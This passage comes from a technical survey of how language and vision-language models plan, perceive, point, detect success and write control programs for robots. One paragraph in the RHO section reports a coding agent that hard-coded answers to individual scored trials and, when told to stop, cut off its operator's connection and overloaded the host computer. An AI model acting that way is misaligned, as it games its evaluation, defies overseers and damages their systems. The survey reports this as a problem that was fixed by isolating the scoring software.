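| House, no strict time limit | 92% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
| House, strict time limit | 49% | 42% | 82% |
| Locked doors that need keys | 0% | 42.7% | 87.7% |

In the first task, the robot could move directly between any two positions, so the planner had little to solve and translation errors made AutoTAMP worse than GPT-4 alone. With a deadline or locked doors, the order of the steps depended on the layout, and the planner's search helped enough for AutoTAMP to outperform GPT-4 alone despite those errors.

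A VLM can also add constraints to a planning problem instead of writing the whole problem. In *Open-World Task and Motion Planning via Vision-Language Model Generated Constraints* (2024), the VLM writes rules about the order of actions and code that restricts positions and motions, and an existing TAMP system finds a plan that satisfies both.

### SayPlan: checking the plan against a map

The language model can also write the plan itself and leave only the checking to conventional software. *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) did this for a 37-room office floor and a three-storey house. It relies on a scene graph, a map that lists floors, rooms, furniture and objects in a hierarchy and records facts such as whether the fridge is open.

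The full graph of the office takes 6,731 tokens, so SayPlan first shows GPT-4 a collapsed version of 878 tokens. GPT-4 expands the rooms that seem relevant and collapses those that turn out not to be. It then writes a plan, a path-finding algorithm fills in the route between rooms, and a simulator steps through the plan on the graph. If the plan has the robot take a banana from a closed fridge, the simulator returns an error saying that the robot cannot pick up the banana, and GPT-4 revises the plan.

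On long tasks, this raised the share of executable plans from 13.3% for GPT-4 alone to 86.6%. Rana and colleagues counted a plan as correct if it did what a person would do to meet the request, and the share of correct plans rose only from 66.7% to 73.3%. A simulator can check whether a fridge door is closed, but not whether the person wanted a different drink. It also takes the locations of objects from the map, so if someone has moved the mug since the mapping, a plan to fetch it from the old place will still pass.

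### Can language models plan without help?

The case for a separate planner is strongest if language models are bad at planning, and Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has argued for years that they are. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) point out that a good plan for an everyday task is weak evidence that a model can plan, because it may have retrieved the plan from its training text. Their benchmark therefore uses puzzles with explicit rules, such as Blocksworld, and includes disguised versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the usual names. These changes should hurt a model that relies on familiar text, but they don't affect a search algorithm.

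In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), neither GPT-3 nor InstructGPT solved any problem with five blocks, although most problems in the test needed eight steps or fewer. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 also performed poorly at generating plans.

In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests candidate plans and external verifiers check them and return any errors. The loop repeats until a plan passes. An accepted plan is therefore correct according to the verifiers' model of the world, even if the language model is unreliable. SayPlan's simulator plays a role similar to that of the verifiers.

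The claim that language models can't plan has held up less well than the proposal. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) reported that a better prompting method let language models beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without outside help. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, weakened the claim further. When Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, it solved nearly all of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and about half of the disguised ones. That drop suggests that familiar wording still helped, but retrieval is a poor explanation for solving half of the disguised problems. Much stronger models have appeared since.

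The blanket claim is therefore out of date, at least for puzzles described in text. A narrower argument for the planner still holds, which is that a language model's plan isn't guaranteed to be correct until something checks it. Developers also still use PDDL, for instance in *UniPlan* (2026), a planner for robots that move around and handle objects.

### A solvable problem about the wrong scene

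LLM+P received an accurate description of the scene in English. A robot has to get the same facts from its cameras, and a planner cannot check whether they are true. Suppose the problem file for the mug wrongly includes `(open dishwasher)`. The file is still valid, so the planner finds a plan, but it has four steps instead of five because it omits opening the door, and the robot drives its gripper into the closed door.

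*Vision-Language Interpreter for Robot Task Planning* (Shirai, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. Its system, ViLaIn, builds the problem file from an image and an instruction. An object detector finds the items, a captioning model describes each one, and GPT-4 turns the captions and positions into an initial state, then writes the goal. If the planner returns an error, GPT-4 explains the likely cause and rewrites the file, up to twice. The researchers generated 100 problem files in each of three domains and compared them with the correct ones.

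| Domain | Planner finds a valid plan | File contains every correct object and fact |
|---|---|---|
| Making a salad | 99% | 71% |
| Blocksworld | 94% | 36% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 58% | 12% |

Some files in the gap may still lead to a correct plan, because the missing facts may not matter for the task. But in Blocksworld, some files described a stack of blocks upside down, and a plan based on such a file starts by moving a block that has others on top of it.

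Error messages from the planner help a lot with files that don't work. In the salad domain, these messages and explanations from GPT-4 raised the share of solvable files from 18% to 99%, and the share with every correct fact from 9% to 71%. But error messages can't reveal that a file describes the wrong scene if the description is consistent with itself. Solvability can also improve while accuracy gets worse. When Shirai and colleagues had GPT-4 write the whole Blocksworld file at once instead of in parts, the share of solvable files rose from 94% to 99%, but the share with every correct fact fell from 36% to 13%. Guo and colleagues point out more generally that an intermediate step can be readable without matching the surroundings.

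*Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) presents a later version of ViLaIn that adds a motion planner and uses that planner's failures to revise the problem file. This can catch a false fact in the file if it makes a movement impossible, but not if every planned movement is still feasible.

In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison between translating and planning, using newer models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL. They tested the models on the simulated Blocksworld images from the ViLaIn study, 102 problems with photographs of real blocks, and 150 simulated household tasks. In the two new sets, the models had to combine several images because no single view showed everything. For the strictest measure, the researchers ran each plan from the true starting state,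 so a plan for the wrong scene counted as a failure.

Every problem file had valid syntax, and all five ways of producing one beat asking the same model for a plan directly. That doesn't settle whether VLMs can plan, because He et al. limited each output to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to reason through plans that averaged 12 steps on the real blocks. They suggest that direct planning likely did worse because it lacked extended reasoning, and note that language models often plan well directly when the problem is in text.

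Qwen3-VL's bottleneck was describing the initial state, specifically the relations between objects, such as which block was on which. GPT-5.2 described the initial state about as accurately as the goal, but it still struggled with the harder tasks that required several views. Both models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. In a typical omission, the model recorded that a block was on the table but not that its top was clear. The planner then treats the block as covered and may find no plan, though this failure shows up before the robot moves.

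## Using language and multimodal models to interpret the scene

The planner in the last example works only as well as the description of the scene it receives. Language and multimodal models can supply that description while other software controls movement. Their output may be a written description, a map that other components can search, a location in the image, or an assessment of whether the last step worked.

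### Describing the scene in words

*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian et al., 2022) connects separately trained models by having them exchange text. In its robot example, an object detector that accepts arbitrary category names lists the blocks and bowls it finds. Given this list in its prompt, a language model writes steps such as "Pick the red block and place it on the blue block", which a policy similar to CLIPort carries out on a simulated arm. The system needed no extra training, and a person can read everything that passes between the models. The robot example was only a demonstration, and the paper reports no success rate for it.

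As with written plans, the drawback is that the words leave out a lot. In their work on captions, Zeng and colleagues found that the system often missed colours and the spatial relationships between objects.

A fluent description may also be based on little of what is in the image. In one experiment on captioning pictures in articles, the language model did about as well from the article's text alone. Either the captions follow the text closely or the model had already seen some of the material in training. A robot's language model could similarly describe what kitchens usually contain instead of what is in the one it sees.

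### PaLM-E: putting the image into the sentence

Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, did away with the caption. A language model converts each token $w_i$ of its input into a vector $\gamma(w_i)$ before doing anything else. PaLM-E adds an encoder $\phi$ that converts an image $O$ into several vectors of the same length, and these take their places among the word vectors:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} \gamma(w_i) & \text{if position } i \text{ holds a text token} \\ \phi(O)_i & \text{if position } i \text{ holds part of the image} \end{cases}$$

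If a prompt contains a photograph and asks whether the robot picked up the mug, an encoder turns the photograph into a series of vectors, which take its place among the word vectors. The rest of the model processes both kinds in the same way. Training adjusts the encoder until the model can predict the right text from the mixture. The output is still text, usually the next step for a separate policy to carry out. The largest version had 562 billion parameters, 540 billion of them from PaLM, the language model SayCan used.

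PaLM-E's main result was that training on other tasks improved robot planning. In a simulated world where a robot had to grasp and stack objects, the model was trained on only 320 examples of each of two planning tasks. With data from that world alone, its success rates were 30.6% and 32.9%. Adding data from other robots and a large amount of general image-and-text data raised them to 74.1% and 74.6%. Robot data made up only 8.9% of the full mixture, but the comparison added both kinds of data at once, so it doesn't separate their effects.

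A different encoder that represents the scene as separate 3D objects did even better, reaching 82.5% and 76.2% without any large-scale data. For tasks that depend on geometry, a better scene representation could therefore help at least as much as more training data.

### From a pixel to a position for the gripper

However a model receives the image, the arm needs a position in metres. Suppose the model has put the mug's handle at pixel (412, 305). The pixel gives only a direction from the camera, because everything along one line of sight lands on the same pixel. A depth camera supplies the missing distance $Z$, and calibration supplies the rest:

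$$X = \frac{(u-c_x)\,Z}{f}, \qquad Y = \frac{(v-c_y)\,Z}{f}, \qquad P_{\text{robot}} = R\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\end{pmatrix} + t$$

Here $(u,v)$ is the pixel, $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(c_x,c_y)$ is the centre of the image. The matrix $R$ and vector $t$ describe the camera's orientation and position relative to the robot's base. With invented but realistic values of $f = 600$, a centre at (320, 240) and a measured depth of 0.80 metres,

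$$X = \frac{92 \times 0.80}{600} = 0.123, \qquad Y = \frac{65 \times 0.80}{600} = 0.087$$

So the handle is 12.3 cm to the right of the camera's centre line and 8.7 cm towards the bottom of the image. Say the camera looks straight down from 88 cm above the counter, 50 cm in front of the arm's base, with the bottom of the image nearest the robot. Measuring forwards, to the left and up from the base, which stands at counter height, the handle is at

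$$P_{\text{robot}} = (0.50-0.087,\; 0-0.123,\; 0.88-0.80) = (0.413,\, -0.123,\, 0.080)$$

The gripper should go 41.3 cm forwards, 12.3 cm to the right and 8 cm above the counter.

A point that is ten pixels off moves the target by 1.3 cm, and a one-degree error in the camera's angle moves it by about 1.4 cm. A wrong depth reading can move it much further. If the chosen pixel falls just beside the handle, or inside its loop, the camera measures the distance to the counter behind it, which is 0.88 metres. The target is then 8 cm too low, and the arm pushes its gripper into the counter.

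The calculation also leaves out the gripper's orientation, so another component has to supply the remaining three numbers of the pose.

### Maps that can be searched by phrase

Huang, Mees and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation*, applied this conversion to every pixel in a robot's video of a building. Their system, VLMaps, uses a network that gives each pixel a vector in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so a pixel showing a sofa gets a vector close to the one for "sofa". Depth places the pixel in the room, and the software projects it onto a floor plan divided into cells. Each cell $i$ stores the average $q_i$ of the vectors that land in it. To search the map, the software converts a list of phrases into vectors $e_j$ and labels each cell with the best match:

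$$\text{label}(i) = \arg\max_j \; q_i \cdot e_j$$

The phrases that name objects are supplied after the map is built, so nobody has to decide in advance which objects will matter. A wheeled robot and a drone can share a map, with "table" on the wheeled robot's list of obstacles but not on the drone's. To follow an instruction, a language model writes calls such as `robot.move_in_between('sink', 'oven')`, and the software looks up the positions of the sink and oven.

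In tests in simulated homes, a robot using VLMaps had to visit four objects in sequence, stopping within a metre of each. Across 91 sequences, it reached the first object in 59% and all four in 15%. With a perfectly labelled map the figures were 91% and 67%, so most of the failures came from the labels rather than driving. On a real robot, VLMaps reached 10 of 20 goals, and the failures came from inaccurate depth and imprecise movement.

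A metre is close enough for finding the sink but far too coarse for grasping a mug. The averaging also represents small objects poorly, because a mug shares its cell with the countertop under it. VLMaps can't tell similar objects apart in a cluttered scene, and it doesn't handle objects that move. *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation* (2025) later built on the same kind of map.

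### Pointing into the image

A point in the current camera image is more precise and doesn't depend on an old map. But the general-purpose VLMs of early 2024 were bad at writing coordinates, so researchers turned the problem into multiple choice.

*PIVOT* (Nasiriany, Xia et al., 2024) draws numbered arrows on the image, each representing a possible movement, and asks GPT-4V which ones best serve the instruction. It then fits a probability distribution to the chosen arrows, samples new arrows from it and asks again. For the mug, the arrows would start out spread across the counter and then gather around it.

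On a real robot told to pick up a Coke can, one round of this got the gripper to the can in 50% of trials but never grasped it. Three rounds, with three runs in parallel, got the gripper to the can in 100% of trials and grasped it in 67%. The extra rounds didn't help on every task. About ten arrows worked best, since additional arrows crowded the image and hid the target.

*MOKA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses marked points instead. GPT-4V first splits the instruction into subtasks and names the objects involved. A segmentation model finds their outlines, and the software marks numbered points on each object and lays a five-by-five grid over the image. GPT-4V then chooses where to grasp, which part of the held object should make contact and where, and which grid squares the hand should pass through before and after contact. The software uses depth measurements to convert the points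 on objects into 3D positions. A point in mid-air has no surface to measure, so GPT-4V also chooses whether the hand should be level with the target or above it.

Over eight subtasks with ten trials each, MOKA, which uses marked points, succeeded 59 times out of 80 without any worked examples. Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a control program, succeeded 58 times, although its prompt included 40 lines of example code. These results don't show that marked points are better than the alternatives. Adding two annotated images to MOKA's prompt produced a clearer gain, raising its total to 75.

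In *RoboPoint*, Yuan, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a VLM to write the coordinates itself, as a list of points in ordinary text. Like PaLM-E, it feeds image vectors into a language model alongside the words. The training data included about 660,000 pairs of simulated images and spatial relations. To teach the model about empty space, the researchers placed an object in a scene, worked out its relation to the things around it, then deleted it and used its former position as the answer. The model could then learn to point at places like "the space left of the plate", where an object detector would find nothing.

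Yuan and colleagues preferred points to boxes because a box often contains clutter. A box around a mug, for example, includes the gap inside the handle, and the centre of the box may not be a good place to grip.

The RoboPoint paper also introduced Where2Place, a benchmark of 100 photographs of homes and offices. Models are scored by the percentage of their predicted points that fall inside an area people had marked. RoboPoint, the specialised model, scored 46.8% and GPT-4o scored 29.1%. RoboPoint was clearly better, but it still put more than half its points in the wrong place.

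Scores have risen a lot since then. On Where2Place, *RoboPIN* (2026) lists 69.5% for Embodied-R1, which has only 3 billion parameters, and 39.7% for GPT-5. General-purpose models have also caught up. On RefSpatial, another pointing benchmark, *RoboPIN* lists 21.6 for GPT-5. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports 75 to 76 for its own model on the benchmark's three parts, and Astra scored higher on all three. GroundingPI's model beat Astra by 73.8 to 65.7 on a test of locating places in context. None of these benchmarks requires a robot to move.

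Newer systems also distinguish between the kinds of location a robot needs. *SpatialPoint* (2026) predicts points on surfaces for grasping and points in the air for placing, which avoids MOKA's rough choice between "level" and "above". *Pointing-VLA* (2026) has separate outputs for a point, a region and a path through the image. For the mug, these could mark the handle, the empty part of the sink and a route around the tap. The motion can then be quite simple. For example, *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) uses one fixed procedure to convert its points into actions for a range of simulated tasks.

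### Why a good point can still miss the mug

Some of MOKA's failures came from bad choices by GPT-4V, such as picking up a broom by the wrong end. In others, GPT-4V chose the right points but the movement failed, as when the gripper narrowly missed a button or let a cable slip.

A benchmark counts any point inside the marked area as correct, but a gripper often needs a more precise one. Two fingers closing on a mug's handle may have about a centimetre to spare, roughly the size of the ten-pixel error in the worked example. Whether the grip holds depends on friction, weight and the shape of the fingers, which an image shows poorly or not at all. Liu and colleagues thought the VLMs of the time could not judge this, so MOKA passes the grasp point to a conventional grasp sampler. The sampler proposes grasps from the object's measured shape, and MOKA uses the one closest to the VLM's point.

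Looking again during the movement would help with small errors, but the view gets worse as the hand approaches the object. Nasiriany and colleagues found that PIVOT chose good directions at the start of a movement and worse ones near the grasp, partly because the object was no longer fully visible. None of the VLMs they tested could choose reliably by depth, even when colours and label sizes showed which arrows pointed forwards or backwards.

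MOKA instead chooses all its points from an image taken at the start of each subtask. *Pointing-VLA* also uses a fixed pick-and-place routine and names closed-loop execution as the next thing to improve.

### Judging whether a step worked

After the gripper closes, the same kind of model can judge whether the action succeeded. The retries in Inner Monologue depended on this judgement. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) treats it as a yes-or-no question about a recording. The researchers trained the VLM Flamingo on recordings from a simulated playroom, a real robot and videos of people, all labelled by human raters. When raters disagreed, as they could even about the mug if it ended up balanced on the rim of the sink, the majority label was used.

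PaLM-E answered the same kind of question for a kitchen robot. It scored 0.91 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while an earlier purpose-built detector scored 0.89. Training on the full data mixture did no better than training on that robot's data alone, so this task did not benefit from the transfer that had helped so much with planning.

Knowing only that an action failed doesn't help a planner choose what to do differently. *AHA* (2024) therefore trained a VLM to explain failures as well as detect them, using failures that its software deliberately produced in simulation. If the explanation is that the gripper closed too far to the left, the robot can adjust its next attempt. However, AHA's explanations stayed close to the types of failure in its training data.

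A convincing explanation doesn't prove that a model's verdict is right. Nasiriany and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V sometimes named the wrong arrow and then gave a plausible justification for it. A success detector could similarly justify a verdict that the robot had moved a mug when the mug is still on the counter.

More recent detectors are accurate on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained an open VLM on 52,598 recorded attempts. The model takes the instruction, ten frames of the attempt and, if available, final frames from other cameras, and returns a probability of success. On 268 new recordings from a type of robot in its training data, it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures.

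Chen also measured how well the model ranks attempts, using the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. This was 0.993 for the familiar robot and 0.890 for unfamiliar robots and laboratories. The model Chen started from scored 0.900 on the unfamiliar set, so the extra training made it no better at judging attempts by robots it hadn't seen.

How often a report of success is false also depends on the robot. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of successes and 95% of failures:

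| Out of 100 attempts | Skill that works 90% of the time | Skill that works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes reported as successes | 85.5 | 28.5 |
| Failures reported as successes | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of success reports that are false | 0.6% | 11% |

The detector is therefore least reliable for weak skills, which need checking most. With the better skill, false alarms would also make the robot repeat 4.5 finished steps in every 100, and a robot that tries to pick up a mug it is already holding can drop it.

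### What the Gemini Robotics ER scores measure

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER ("embodied reasoning") models combine most of these outputs. They are VLMs specialised for reasoning about space, time and physical tasks. The latest, ER 2, takes text, images, video and audio but returns only text, so it can supervise other components but doesn't drive motors itself. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work.

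| Measure | Model | Score | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument reading | ER 1.6 | 86%, or 93% with zooming and code | Read a gauge or level indicator from an image |
| Progress classification | ER 2 | 57.4% | Put a video frame into one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete |
| Moment finding | ER 2 | 91.3%, mean error 0.96 s | Find the frame where a particular event happens |

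The instrument-reading task came from work with Boston Dynamics, whose Spot robot photographs gauges in industrial plants. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report success rates of 23% for the previous ER model and 67% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model. ER 1.6 scores 86%, rising to 93% when it can zoom in on the dial, point to the needle and tick marks, and run code to work out the proportions. The task tests fine visual detail well, but it involves no handling of objects. The success rate also doesn't show how far off the wrong readings were, which matters a great deal for a pressure gauge.

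For success detection, ER 1.6 can combine several camera views, which helps when the arm blocks one of them. ER 2 judges video instead of still images. For example, a final photograph of a mug in the sink wouldn't show that the robot had dropped it there. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that video lets ER 2 catch spills and slips partway through a task, and that it was the most accurate of the models they compared. A correct verdict helps only if it changes what the robot does next, and Guo and colleagues count it as part of the robot's feedback only in that case.

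The progress score of 57.4% is well above the 20% expected from guessing at random among five equally common bands. If a task is 39% complete, the measure penalizes an answer of 40–60% as much as one of 80–100%, although the first would hardly affect a robot and the second could make it move on too early. Progress estimates can also serve as a reward in training, where such errors would affect what the robot learns.

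For moment finding, the average error of 0.96 seconds matters more than the 91.3%. At the programming speed of 250 millimetres per second, a robot's hand travels 24 cm in that time. If the robot opened its gripper that much too early on the way to the sink, the mug could land on the counter. The test only measures how accurately the event is located in the video, so the error doesn't include any delay before the arm reacts.

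## Writing robot control programs in advance

A point on a mug's handle is useful only if software acts on it. People wrote that software in most of the systems so far, but a language model can also write it, since its training text includes a lot of code. The model writes the program in advance, and the program then runs the robot without the model.

### Code as Policies

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses Codex, a variant of GPT-3 trained on code, to write robot control programs. The prompt opens with import statements, which list the functions the program may call. Worked examples follow, each with an instruction written as a code comment and the code that carries it out. The new instruction comes last, also as a comment, and the model writes the code for it.

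Some of the functions handle perception, such as `get_pos`, which uses an object detector to return the position of an object named in the program. Others move the robot. `put_first_on_second`, for example, picks up one object and places it on another or at a given position. The software checks each program before running it and rejects any that contain imports or certain commands that could run hidden code. This check can't detect a program that moves the arm to the wrong place.

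The model may also call a function that doesn't exist yet. The software parses the program, finds the missing functions and has the model write each one from its name and arguments. If a new function calls another missing one, the process repeats. On 37 robotics programming problems, this method raised the share solved by the largest Codex model from 81% to 95%. A smaller Codex model gained only three percentage points.

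Code can express quantities that a list of skills leaves out. In one example in the prompt, the code moved a bowl "toward the left" by 0.3 metres. When the instruction was to move a block "a bit to the right", the model wrote code that moved it 0.1 metres. The model also wrote loops, such as one that moves a block 5 cm at a time until the block is no longer to the left of a bowl.

The researchers compared three methods on a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls. One method, CLIPort, had learned from 30,000 demonstrations, while the other two used language models with only examples in a prompt.

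| Tasks | CLIPort | Planner that writes plain English | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, familiar | 79% | 86% | 97% |
| Several steps, new instructions and objects | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Precise positions, familiar | 97% | not applicable | 89% |
| Precise positions, new instructions and objects | 0% | not applicable | 62% |

CLIPort was the most accurate at placing objects in familiar tasks but failed completely at new ones. Liang and colleagues also ran their system on real robot arms and a kitchen robot but reported no success rates for those runs.

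### A program for the mug

A model might write this program for "put the mug in the sink". The lines marked S depend on functions that a person supplied. Positions are in metres.

```
# put the mug in the sink
sink = get_box("sink")                             # S
others = [get_pos(n) for n in objects_in("sink")]  # S
spot = free_spot(sink, others)
for attempt in range(3):
    pick(get_pos("mug"))                           # S
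    if gripper_width() > 0.005:                    # S
        place(spot)                                # S
        break
```

Nobody supplied `free_spot`, so the model writes it next:

```
def free_spot(box, others):
    xs = np.linspace(box.x_min + 0.05, box.x_max - 0.05, 10)
    ys = np.linspace(box.y_min + 0.05, box.y_max - 0.05, 10)
    spots = [(x, y) for x in xs for y in ys]
    return max(spots, key=lambda s: min(math.dist(s, o) for o in others))
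```

This function lays a grid of 100 points over the sink and returns the one farthest from its nearest object. This would be hard for a language model to do reliably in words, but the computer does the arithmetic exactly. As with a plan in plain English, only the supplied functions may need robot training, and a person can check the logic before the robot moves. Here the robot tries to grasp the mug up to three times and counts a grasp as successful if the fingers stay more than 5 mm apart.

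The S lines contain most of the robotics. For example, `pick` has to choose a grasp, solve the inverse kinematics and avoid the tap. Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* that programmers often build such functions around measurements of particular objects, so a new object can require new code.

The program also has a bug. If the sink is empty, `min` has nothing to compare and Python stops with an error, which a test with plates in the sink would not reveal. Other failures, such as dropping the mug on the way, would produce no error, and the program would end as if it had worked. The model could have handled these cases only by writing code for them before they occurred, which is the main weakness of writing the program in advance. Talwar and colleagues describe Code as Policies as open-loop for a related reason. Its programs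 could check the scene while they ran, but the model had no chance to debug them.

### ProgPrompt's assertions

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) included assertions in its example programs to encourage the model to plan for problems. An assertion states a fact that should hold before the next action and what to do if it doesn't. In a program for putting salmon in a microwave, the assertions before the final step check that the robot is holding the salmon, that the microwave is close and that its door is open. If the door is closed, the program opens it. The same kind of check would help a robot get a mug out of a closed dishwasher. An assertion resembles a precondition in PDDL, except that the model has to write it each time and could leave it out.

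In VirtualHome, GPT-3 completed 34% of tasks when the examples contained both assertions and comments explaining each group of steps. Without assertions it completed 28%, without comments 30%, and without either 18%. The test had only ten tasks with five runs each, and the drop from removing assertions alone was no larger than the variation between runs. Codex completed 40% of tasks.

Checking an assertion requires reliable information about the scene. In VirtualHome, the software gave a language model the relevant part of the simulator's record and asked whether the assertion held, so these programs still depended on a model while they ran. On a real arm, Singh and colleagues left the assertions out because real-world conditions were uncertain. The arm had a single function, `grab_and_putin`, so the mug program would be only one line long.

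### Voyager: storing programs that work

In Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools, agents can mostly avoid the problem of perception because software can read the state of the game directly. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write programs for a Minecraft character and kept the ones that worked.

GPT-4 first proposes a task based on the character's possessions and surroundings and on which earlier tasks succeeded or failed. The researchers call this an automatic curriculum. GPT-4 then writes a program to complete the task. The game runs the program and returns any errors, along with messages such as which materials are missing. GPT-4 can revise the program for up to four rounds. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task is complete, a step called self-verification. If it is, the software stores the program with a vector representing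 its description. For each later task, the software retrieves the five most relevant programs, which new code can call.

Voyager made an iron tool after an average of 21 rounds of prompting, while AutoGPT, the best of three other language-model agents tested, took 135. Voyager also made a diamond tool, but in only one of three runs. The researchers then put the character in a new world with no possessions and set four unfamiliar tasks. Voyager completed all 12 attempts. The stored programs mainly saved time, since Voyager still completed 11 attempts without them but needed more rounds.

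Replacing the curriculum with random tasks cut the number of different items the character found by 93%, because many tasks were assigned before the character could do them. Removing self-verification cut it by 73%. Without that step, the system had no good way to decide whether to retry a task or move on.

These results transfer only partly to robots. GPT-4 received no images, and an existing software library handled the character's movements. A stored program for making a shovel works whenever the character has the materials, while a stored grasp can fail on a mug with a slightly thicker handle.

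### CaP-X: taking away the supplied functions

How much of a program's success comes from the model, and how much from the functions people wrote for it? Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested this with 12 models on seven simulated tasks, which ranged from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. Each model wrote one program per trial, without seeing what happened when it ran. The researchers varied how much help it had:

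| Level | Functions available | Source of object positions | Examples of how to use the functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact simulator data | No |
| S2 | High-level | Cameras and perception models | No |
| S3 | Low-level | Cameras and perception models | Yes |
| S4 | Low-level | Cameras and perception models | No |

If the model has only low-level functions, it must write a whole program to do what `pick(get_pos("mug"))` does. The program has to call a segmentation network to find the mug's pixels, convert them into 3D points, work out a grasp pose and pass it to an inverse-kinematics solver.

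Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. Crashes explain only part of the decline, so programs that ran without errors must also have failed more often. But the high-level functions also limit what a program can do. With low-level functions, some models wrote fallback methods for finding an object, which the fixed high-level functions didn't allow.

At S4, programs written by seven of the paper's authors succeeded in 88.5% of trials, and no model matched that rate. The people had an advantage because they could run and debug their programs, while each model had one attempt. The result is therefore stronger evidence that testing helps than that people are better programmers.

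Most models improved when the researchers next let them see a program's printed output and error messages and write more code during the trial. Adding camera images made the results worse than text alone, but adding a separate VLM's written descriptions of what had changed made them better. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions than it had in a single attempt with high-level ones.

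Fu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro search the successful low-level programs for recurring functions, which produced a library of nine functions that people hadn't designed. Their agent, CaP-Agent0, combines this library with the text feedback and several candidate programs per turn. It matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, but it does this by rewriting code while the robot is working. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) report in *RHO* that CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 68.29% of trials with up to 66 model calls in each, and in 24% when it had to write one program with no visual feedback or later corrections.

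Training can also improve a model's first attempt. Fu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs that worked in simulation. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% in simulation and from 12% to 76% on a real arm, where it had 25 trials.

### Rehearsing the program, then freezing it

The human programmers in CaP-X could test their code before the scored trials. Several systems from 2026 let a coding agent do the same. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs by itself over many steps. It works on the program in simulation or on the robot, and the finished version then runs unchanged.

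In RHO, the agent edits a folder of program files, runs them in a simulator, reads the errors and edits again. The search keeps any version that does best on at least one test case, even if it does poorly overall, because the final program often descends from a version that was not the best overall at the time. After 200 rounds on seven Robosuite tasks, nearly the same set as in CaP-X, the selected program succeeded in 70.0% of 700 trials without calling a language model. The search had used only 10 of the 100 starting arrangements for each task. The search cost $2,821, while a single coding session cost about $3 and produced a program that succeeded in 30% of trials.

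The extra spending produced code that handles contingencies. The final program accepts a grasp only if the arm can reach both the grasping position and the lifted one. It measures how the object sits in the gripper and adjusts the placement accordingly. After acting, it checks the scene again and tries a different plan if the step has failed. Results still varied by task. RHO passed objects between two arms in 86% of trials, compared with 20% for CaP-Agent0, but restacked cubes in only 54%, compared with 89% for CaP-Agent0.

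Elmaaroufi and colleagues also had to stop the agent from cheating. In an early run, an agent cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the host computer after they had told it to stop hard-coding answers to individual trials. Later versions kept the agent away from the scoring software.

*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents Graph-as-Policy, which is meant for jobs that a robot repeats with some variation, such as packing groceries. Its agents build a graph whose nodes are ready-made modules for perception, planning and control, and whose connections carry data or decide what runs next. Software checks that the connections are valid. The agents then revise the graph in simulation, and the system rejects any change that lowers success or speed on 100 new arrangements.

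The first graph for making popcorn on a stove succeeded in only 33% of simulated trials because the gripper kept missing the pan. Over ten iterations, the agents changed the grasping method, directed the perception module to the handle and corrected where the robot set the pan down. Success rose to 94% in simulation, and the same graph worked in 18 of 20 trials on a real robot. No coding agent is involved while the graph runs, although some nodes can still call a VLM to find objects. A single pick-and-place took an average of 67 seconds on the real robot, compared with an industry standard of about 7 seconds, according to Chen and colleagues.

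*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps the agent find the cause of a failure by recording the inputs, outputs and images around every function call. In one task, a robot kept failing to approach a radio on a table. The record showed that the robot had located the radio correctly, but the program was sending it to a position too close to the table's edge, which the collision software rejected. The agent added code to try other directions and stored the fix as written advice for later tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, these records and the repairs they allowed raised average success on LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered household tasks, from 14% to 62%. Searching over several alternative programs raised it further, to 72%.

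Stronger models have nearly solved that benchmark. With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% across 80 tasks. One of the harder tasks was putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Programs written by the slightly older Opus 5 failed at this in all 50 test arrangements, even after a second try with the full library of advice. The wider search raised the success rate to only 42%.

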